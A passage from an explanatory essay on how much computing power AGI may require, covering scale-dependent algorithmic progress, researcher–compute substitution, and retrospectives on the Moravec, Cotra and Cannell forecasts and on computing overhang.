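gain = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*).

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents *α* and *β* are equal, because *C* drops out, and it grows with compute if *β* is larger. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the gain grows as about *C*^0.28. By the same fit, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the stricter threshold as the easier one. Since 100^0.28 is about 3.6, the gain should rise from 7.9 to roughly 29, as they reported.

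Here is a simpler case, in which a new method saves a factor of 10 at 10^18 FLOP and the gain grows as *C*^0.2. Going from 10^18 to 10^24 multiplies compute by 10^6, so the gain grows by (10^6)^0.2, or about 15.8:

| Compute with the old method | Gain | Compute with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP | 1 | 10^13 FLOP |
| 10^18 FLOP | 10 | 10^17 FLOP |
| 10^21 FLOP | 40 | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP |
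| 10^24 FLOP | 158 | 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP |

Below 10^13 FLOP, the new method would perform worse than the old one, so someone who tested it only on tiny models would see no reason to use it.

This kind of gain favours developers with large computers, but it can still save a lot of hardware. In the last row, it cuts a training run on a GeForce RTX 5090 at peak speed from about 300 years to two. If AGI would need an enormous amount of compute with current methods, a scale-dependent gain might help more than a fixed one, though it would help least with the small models that researchers can most easily study.

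Gundlach and colleagues found very little difference in exponent between a current Transformer and one without the later improvements (0.093 against 0.089), so those improvements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. They found a second scale-dependent gain from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any extra compute into the model. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that model and text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but their results differ increasingly at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and by a factor of more than 40 at 10^25 FLOP.

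They then multiplied the gains at the 2023 scale:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

The team's own total, before rounding, is 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. The original estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. Better data may account for some of that gap, since the team ran no experiments on data.

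One estimate is that, for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of just 20. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold over the same decade, so at that scale it may have helped more than better algorithms did.

### How far the small experiments reach

Those figures depend on a very long extrapolation. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the figures hold only if the lines stay straight while compute grows more than 60,000-fold. When the team changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the 88% share is more reliable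 than the total, though it also comes from the extrapolation.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers took years to learn how best to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned both designs, but can't rule out that better settings would narrow the gap or change the exponent.

A scale-dependent gain also makes the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on the older design used for comparison. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, without changing the design, their efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because that gain rises with compute, but would stay at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. A fast trend measured against an old design therefore doesn't show that anyone is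 still finding better algorithms.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat Gundlach's evidence as conclusive that past progress favoured large scales. They describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it:

capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithm and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until *T* grows as well. Under the usual formula, *A* × *T*, the same improvement would raise capability to 10,000.

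But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing. A company that expects to have ten times the hardware in two years has little reason to look for a method that works best on its current hardware. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might look elsewhere and find more efficiency gains at small scale. We can't tell how many from the historical record, since hardware never stopped growing.

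Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to identify which inventions would still help if the available hardware stayed fixed. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all until compute is large. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and classed it as compute-dependent. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which each reduced it by a factor of about 1.7, as compute-independent. The largest gains on their list were all compute-dependent.

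They then tested some of these methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way to run the attention step | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

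A gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient. Both compute-dependent methods did this in the smaller model and had little effect in the larger one, which fits the theory. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also changed with scale, falling by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. The researchers had the resources to test only two sizes, and they stopped training after 50,000 steps instead of the roughly 600,000 that the full-size model needs.

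The table's gains for the two attention methods in the larger model are also puzzling. Both methods finished with a slightly or clearly lower loss than the unmodified model, which should give them a gain of at least 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition. Their experiment is good evidence that some improvements work on small machines, but weak evidence about how any of these gains change with scale.

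They also cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained under American restrictions on chip exports. Training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but even if the numbers are right, 2.8 million hours on data-centre chips is far beyond the reach of a small laboratory. The comparison supports the claim that better algorithms can replace some hardware, but it doesn't show that they can replace most of it.

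### Can researchers replace experiments?

To discover better algorithms, researchers can think harder, read more papers and choose their experiments more carefully, but eventually they have to try their ideas on a computer. Economists would ask whether researchers and computing power for experiments are substitutes, like coal and gas for heating a house, or complements, like left and right shoes.

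The elasticity of substitution puts a number on this. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. The difference becomes very large when one input grows and the other doesn't. Here is what happens in a standard model if a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers, human or artificial, with the same compute. I have given the two inputs equal weight:

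| Elasticity | Growth in useful research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could never more than double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated headcount, wages, research compute and the price of compute. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

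They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the size of the best current models, instead of just FLOP. The number of such experiments is research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. In this version, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

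The answers differ because compute became cheaper while leading models became much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while the compute used to train a leading model grows a hundredfold. An experiment at full size then costs ten times as much. If compute is measured in FLOP, a company that buys more of it per researcher is responding to a lower price, but if it is measured in full-size experiments, the company is paying more to keep running the same number.

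The available data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and no direct figures for research compute in most of them. They assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments using the other 90%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

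The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

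The most important unknown is probably how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-size test. But small tests can mislead. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models his team had tested. The error wasted little computing power at that size, but much more when developers applied the rule to much larger models.

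### Progress with the hardware held fixed

AI systems now do some of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could make progress accelerate without more chips or people. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. For this loop to speed up by itself, each improvement has to lead to a proportionally larger one.

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that a given percentage increase in effort eventually brings the same percentage increase in efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least

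1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%.

Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in early 2025, and the models had gained 16 points since then, so the increase works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true value may be even further below the threshold, but they expect it to rise as models improve.

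If the figure falls short of 15%, algorithms can still improve after hardware stops improving, but each further improvement takes longer. The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. Two of the researchers write in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the calibration is "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

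AI systems that do research also need hardware to run on. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats running AI researchers as a separate use of compute from training and experiments. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more of these researchers, so better algorithms can relieve a shortage of research labour. Whether they can also relieve a shortage of experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which nobody has been able to estimate precisely.

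### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by machine learning pioneer Rich Sutton, gives the best-known general argument that good algorithms depend on hardware. Sutton draws on 70 years of AI research, in which researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that could use more computation outperformed those programs. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as the most successful of these methods.

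Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use people's understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. Sutton's explanation is that researchers often behave as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a great deal more of it becomes available over slightly longer than a typical project.

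The best algorithm can depend on the hardware. A hand-built chess program may beat a rival program on a small computer but lose to it on a large one, because it gains less from the extra computation. Researchers with small machines may therefore pick the wrong algorithm for large ones.

Algorithms still matter under Sutton's argument, since search and learning are algorithms too. The argument is also little help in estimating the minimum hardware needed, since later chess programs could match Deep Blue on a PC from 1994. Its evidence comes from decades in which computing became steadily cheaper, so it is a weaker guide to what researchers would find if prices stopped falling.

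### A small group with a new idea

Byrnes expects the decisive discovery to need much less hardware. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that language models lack a fairly simple and much more powerful way of learning, which the human cortex shows is possible. He thinks a small group could find it and then go from unimpressive early versions to superintelligence with very little further research. In that case, large companies' experiments with language models would matter much less, because they would be refining a different method.

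The history of the Transformer gives this some support. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the basic version from the original 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, which a GeForce RTX 5090 could do in about nine hours at peak speed. It matched or beat translation systems that had used more than 20 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues saw its advantage over LSTMs in far smaller models, and ran their final experiments in three days on eight older NVIDIA chips. So researchers could tell that the Transformer was better without training large models, although most of its benefit appears at large scale.

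That figure leaves out the failed attempts before the successful one, and the Transformer may have been an unusually easy case. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. A small group would probably discard such an algorithm. It could find only methods that look promising on the hardware it has, and we don't know whether the method Byrnes has in mind is one of them.

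His answer depends on how much computation the finished system needs. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to run it, twenty years of learning takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 gaming cards at peak speed could do in about ten weeks. A small company could then test its idea at full size and wouldn't have to rely on small experiments, which might be misleading. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the same test would take those cards 200 years, and the company would need either a data centre or a reliable way to learn from smaller experiments.

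## What forecasts based on the brain got right and wrong

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when AGI will arrive. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and we can check the assumptions behind the others.

### Moravec's forecast

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of the figure in Carlsmith's account. He extended a graph of computing power to predict that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* discusses the forecast and includes a fictional Moravec who expects human-level AI at around the same time. Yudkowsky says the hardware actually arrived in 2008, so the hardware forecast, made two decades earlier, was off by only a couple of years.

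Others give different dates for when the book predicted AI would arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, says 2010 to 2020, and Cannell says around 2028. But if Moravec meant that AI would arrive with the supercomputers, he was wrong.

Underestimating the brain's computing power explains only part of this. The Moravec character in Yudkowsky's dialogue points out that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. In 2012, Japan's K computer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, a thousand times Moravec's figure. By 2020, Fugaku had passed the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but nobody had a program that made either machine as capable as a person.

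The record therefore shows that brain-scale hardware is not enough by itself. It doesn't show that 10^13 operations per second would be too few with the right program, because nobody had that program to test. It is also no evidence that this much hardware is necessary.

Moravec also counted only the compute needed to run an AGI, not the compute needed to train it. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take a machine with 10^13 FLOP/s about 1,000 years. So even if such a machine could have run an AGI, nobody could have trained one on it with today's methods. Carlsmith points out in his study for Open Philanthropy that training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't know how to write directly. A forecast that includes training compute therefore accounts for some of the difficulty of creating the software, which Moravec's forecast left out.

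Karnofsky still found the forecast impressive. In 2021 he expected AI to transform the world around 2060, which would make Moravec much closer than the many people who did not expect such a change in the foreseeable future.

### The unknown function

Yudkowsky's diagnosis is that the date of AGI depends on three things, and Moravec had a graph of only one of them. AGI becomes possible in the first year *t* when

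*H*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)),

where *H* is the hardware available, *K* is what people know about building minds, and *R* is the hardware they would need given that knowledge. Computing power has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky thinks we know almost nothing about *R*. Moravec in effect treated *R* as a constant equal to the brain's computation.

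To predict a date from a trend, you need to know the starting point as well as the rate, as with algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if you knew the law was true, you couldn't predict the date without knowing today's minimum.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most elaborate attempt to estimate that starting point. She released her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020 and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". The report forecasts the arrival of a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on the system's effects, such a model may arrive before or after AGI.

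She asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford it. To estimate the compute, she used six biological anchors, quantities from biology that might be similar to the amount needed.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, it comes to 10^24 FLOP.

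The evolution anchor covers every nervous system since the first neurons. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes her calculation. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Over roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution, the total is

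10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

Three more anchors start from the brain's speed. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog post, Cotra compared things people had designed with things that had evolved, and decided to allow an AI ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP/s. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, it would have 10^15 parameters. She then extrapolated from existing networks to estimate that training would take

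*H* × 10^30 FLOP,

where *H* is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. On a slot machine, you find out in a second. If you start a company, it might take ten years. Dividing the formula by 10^16 FLOP/s leaves 10^14 × *H* seconds, so it amounts to learning from about 10^14 examples that each last *H* seconds. Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, and used a short, a medium and a long one.

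The last anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution produced large brains by selecting among short genomes, and engineers might do something similar.

Epoch AI summarised the results in 2022:

| Anchor | Middle estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15 or 20% |
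| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15 or 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | | 10% |

Published accounts of the anchors disagree, but most of the differences can be explained. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000 because she thought a model was unlikely to learn as efficiently as a child. Adjusting for what AI could already do brought the figure to 10^28. Alexander gives the neural network anchors as 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, which are the formula's results for the shortest horizon in each range. Epoch AI gives figures near the middle of each range. The weight Alexander gives the short horizon is also the one Epoch AI gives the long horizon, and vice versa.

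The largest discrepancy is in the estimates of evolution's computation. Alexander's later retrospective on the report gives 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* attributes 10^45 to Ege Erdil, who used thermodynamics to estimate the computation needed to simulate the whole Earth, so Alexander may have mixed up the two. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"* objects that Cotra counted the animals' brains but left out the world they lived in, which the higher figure includes. Simulating the Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to 10^60. Other estimates, based on the energy that animals use, are slightly below Cotra's, at 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40.

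### How the anchors became a date

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

A simplified version of her calculation shows where 2050 comes from. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Twelve halvings of the price by 2050 would raise that to 4 × 10^20. Twelve halvings of the compute needed would make each FLOP worth about 4,000 of those in 2020. If the American economy grew from $20 trillion at 3% a year, spending would have hit its limit by then, at about $500 billion. The effective compute of the largest training run would be

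5 × 10^11 dollars × 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × 4,000 ≈ 8 × 10^35 FLOP.

That is more than the middle estimates for four of the anchors, which together have 60 to 65% of the weight. The full model gives a lower probability, partly because Cotra spread each anchor over several orders of magnitude and limited how far algorithms could improve. It put the chance of a transformative model at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

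Alexander tested how much the date depended on her choices. He changed the weights of the anchors, cut the spending limit to a tenth, assumed slower economic growth and a slower fall in prices, and let algorithms improve faster. The median moved only to about 2065. With his settings, four of the six anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070, even though their compute requirements differed by many orders of magnitude. Because effective compute grows exponentially, even a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only a few years when growth is fast.

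But the same growth makes the date very sensitive to the growth rates, and Alexander's faster algorithms partly cancelled his slower hardware.

### Was it an upper bound?

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a more complicated calculation. Her numbers were for a brain-sized neural network trained by the methods of 2020, and he expected people to build AGI by some other method, so her numbers wouldn't apply. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a spaceship would have to be as big as the Moon.

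Yudkowsky also found the date suspicious. He cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasts always put AI 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit the rule very well. His own median estimate for transformative AI was then about 40 years away, and he knew people who had read Cotra's report and expected it within 15 years.

His main reply was that the report provides a soft upper limit on the date. If training a giant model would work, somebody will have done it or found a cheaper way by the time it is affordable, so a new method can only bring the date forward. Cotra had made a similar argument in the report, but she treated her result as a rough central estimate because other things could cause delays, such as a shortage of suitable data or the time needed to test a model.

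This answers the complaint that she had ignored new methods. Yudkowsky replied that the limit holds only if the giant model would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected GPT-4 to reach. Later models are evidence against that prediction, since GPT-4.5 scored well above GPT-4 without reasoning at length before answering. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also changed the architecture and the training.

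A reader of the draft report defended it on different grounds. He compared it to a climate model, which lets people enter their own assumptions and see what follows, rather than just extending a line of past temperatures. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the training requirement and choose how fast it falls. People can use the same structure even if they disagree about many of the inputs, but it can't provide a value for an input that nobody knows.

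### What the trends did

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then he considered a median in the 2050s implausible, since most informed estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson. Here are the yearly growth rates:

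| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The expected figure for physical compute is calculated from Cotra's forecasts for spending and prices. Those forecasts were fairly close, even though Cotra made them years before companies built most of today's giant data centres. On a logarithmic scale, over three quarters of the error came from the forecast for algorithms.

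She had warned that this was the part she had researched least. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers made faster progress on narrow tests than they would on a transformative model. Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than on AlexNet, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. However, keeping the 1.7 figure would have removed only about a third of the error in this rate.

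To see the effect on the date, take Alexander's round figure of 12 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and human-level AI. The number of years needed to cross that gap is 12 ÷ log10(yearly growth):

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times, Cotra's assumptions for after 2025 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times, Alexander's figure for what she expected | 22 | 2042 |
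| 8.3 times, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times, as measured | 12 | 2032 |

Her median was later than a constant rate of 3.6 would imply because she expected spending to grow quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, as the first row shows. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model, which also lets AI speed up AI research, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

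The new date doesn't yet show that the method works, because researchers have checked the growth rates but only the arrival of AGI can test the estimated gap of 12 orders of magnitude. If the true gap is 16 orders, the date becomes 2036, provided that the measured growth rate lasts. That is a large assumption, because physical compute would have to grow about 600-fold every five years. A hardware slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress if many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

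Alexander thinks progress since 2020 has ruled out the anchor based on a horizon of seconds, because METR's tests show that AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model must run in training before it gets feedback. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts. If models trained largely this way can do tasks that take people hours, that is evidence for a short horizon, and so for a lower computing requirement.

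The critics of 2021 and 2022 also have a mixed record. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and remarked almost in passing that its forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. The second point mattered far more. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain rates, and the model did give only an 8% chance of a date before 2030.

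Others erred in the opposite direction. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put figures from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, into Cotra's model, which then gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The median superforecaster's own estimate was 3.75%, and the group's forecast of the most expensive training run by 2024 had already proved wrong.

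Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but so far not for the reason he stressed. He expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander thinks that hasn't happened. Some of Alexander's critics reply that reasoning models were such a method, because they greatly improved performance without the usual increase in training compute. Alexander thinks they are too small a change to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. How far they count as a new paradigm depends partly on the definition, but a model like Cotra's, which tracks only training compute, can't account for them properly.

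### Cannell's total-compute model

In 2022, Cannell proposed a simpler model that uses animals as well as people. He suggested that the capability of a brain or an artificial network depends mainly on

*P* = *C* × *T*,

where *C* is the computation it performs per unit of time and *T* is how long it learns. *P* is therefore the training compute of a single lifetime, with nothing added for evolution. He ranked a selection of brains and AI systems by his estimates of this total:

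| System | Lifetime or training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honeybee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

The order looks sensible, and the human brain fits into it without needing a special design. Cannell thinks it is an ordinary primate brain that grew larger and learned for longer, until people could pass knowledge on through language. He extrapolated the growth in training compute and expected AI to match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and people between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

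His dates now look more plausible than Cotra's, although he was writing two years later. His threshold is more doubtful, because GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice his human figure, and few people would say that it matched humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. He had allowed for this by calling *P* a constraint on capability and accepting that AGI might need new algorithms. He also assumed that a system had enough capacity to store what it learned, and by his estimate the brain's capacity is hundreds of times GPT-3's. These conditions let a defender of the model explain almost any shortfall after the fact.

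The ranking itself is also hard to test. People can agree that a cat is cleverer than a worm, but there is no obvious way to decide whether GPT-3 is cleverer than a raven. As a joke, Cannell included the computers that maintained the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They had performed 5 × 10^28 operations and learned nothing, so computation builds intelligence only when it is used to run a learning algorithm.

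### Why people need so much less

Published estimates put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, that is as much computation as 500 people's brains do while growing up. It would equal 50,000 people at 10^13 FLOP/s and still 5 people at 10^17 FLOP/s.

When Alexander explained the lifetime anchor in 2022, he reasoned that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, developers would soon reach human-level AI by accident. They have since trained models with far more than that. If today's models aren't AGI, current training methods are less efficient than a child's learning by at least the ratio of the compute used to 10^24 FLOP. This is evidence only about the methods developers have used, and a better method could still need no more than 10^24 FLOP.

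One likely explanation is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain's wiring and the way it learns, so perhaps part of the training took place before birth. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, which is too little to contain much of what an adult knows, but it can contain a very good learning method, just as a short program can train a model that fills terabytes.

If evolution's main contribution was the learning method, its 10^41 FLOP were discovery compute. Engineers would have to find the method only once, and could then train each new system with roughly a lifetime's worth of computation. Repeating the search for every system would take 17 orders of magnitude more. Inheritance gives no reason to think this would be necessary, because children get the results of evolution without going through it again.

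The brain's size may help too. It has far more synapses than GPT-3 has parameters, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example.

People clearly learn from fewer words than language models do, but not necessarily from less data. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10^16 bits through all the senses, around a thousand times the data used to train Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model. Much of that sensory data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. People can also act on the world to find out what they want to know, whereas a model trained on text learns only from the examples it is given.

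A large language model also learns dozens of languages and facts from more books than anyone could read, so some of the extra computation produces knowledge that no single person has. A company can train the model once and run any number of copies, while every person has to grow up separately, so five hundred lifetimes of computation is not much for a system that could do the work of thousands of people.

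None of these explanations comes with a number, so we can't tell whether together they account for a factor of 500.

### Hardware that is waiting for an algorithm

If a much more efficient learning method exists, there is already a great deal of hardware that could run it. This surplus is called a computing overhang, and it grows the longer the method goes undiscovered. Moravec's failed forecast may be an example. If 10^13 operations per second is enough to run a human-level mind, people have had the hardware since at least 2008, and a single GeForce RTX 5090 can now perform about ten times that many.

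Software has produced sudden jumps of this kind before. In 2010, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology described a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware had become about 1,000 times faster, and algorithms about 43,000 times faster. A 1988 computer running the new algorithm would therefore have solved the problem much faster than a 2003 computer running the old one.

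If researchers found an AGI algorithm today that ran at human speed on 10^14 FLOP/s, Meta's Prometheus data centre could run 15 million copies, counting only arithmetic. If the algorithm could also learn with a human lifetime's worth of computation, 10^24 FLOP, Prometheus could do the training arithmetic in about eleven minutes. If the discovery came five years later, and the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months until then, that site would be about 380 times as powerful as Prometheus and could run nearly six billion copies as soon as the first one was ready.

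If the algorithm needed 10^17 FLOP/s, the same site could run 15,000 copies today and about six million in five years. The overhang would be smaller at each date, but a delay would increase it by the same factor.

Scaling up current methods would lead to AGI more gradually, because developers would see their largest models approach human level and the first AGI might need most of the hardware at one site to train. After training, the same site could still run many copies. If each copy used roughly 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, as a leading model does, and generated 100 tokens per second, Prometheus would have enough arithmetic capacity for more than 35 million copies. If developers then made the algorithm more efficient, the same chips could run even more.

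Some people who work on AI safety conclude that it would be better to discover AGI algorithms early, while there is less hardware to run them on (a smaller "hardware overhang"). Fewer people could then run an AGI at first, and governments would have more time to agree on rules. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives this argument very little weight, because if one gaming PC is enough to run an AGI, the overhang is already enormous. His answer depends on his low estimate of the compute needed. If an AGI takes 10^17 FLOP/s to run, each one would need about 1,000 gaming graphics cards, and the number of people who can afford them still depends on when the algorithm is discovered.
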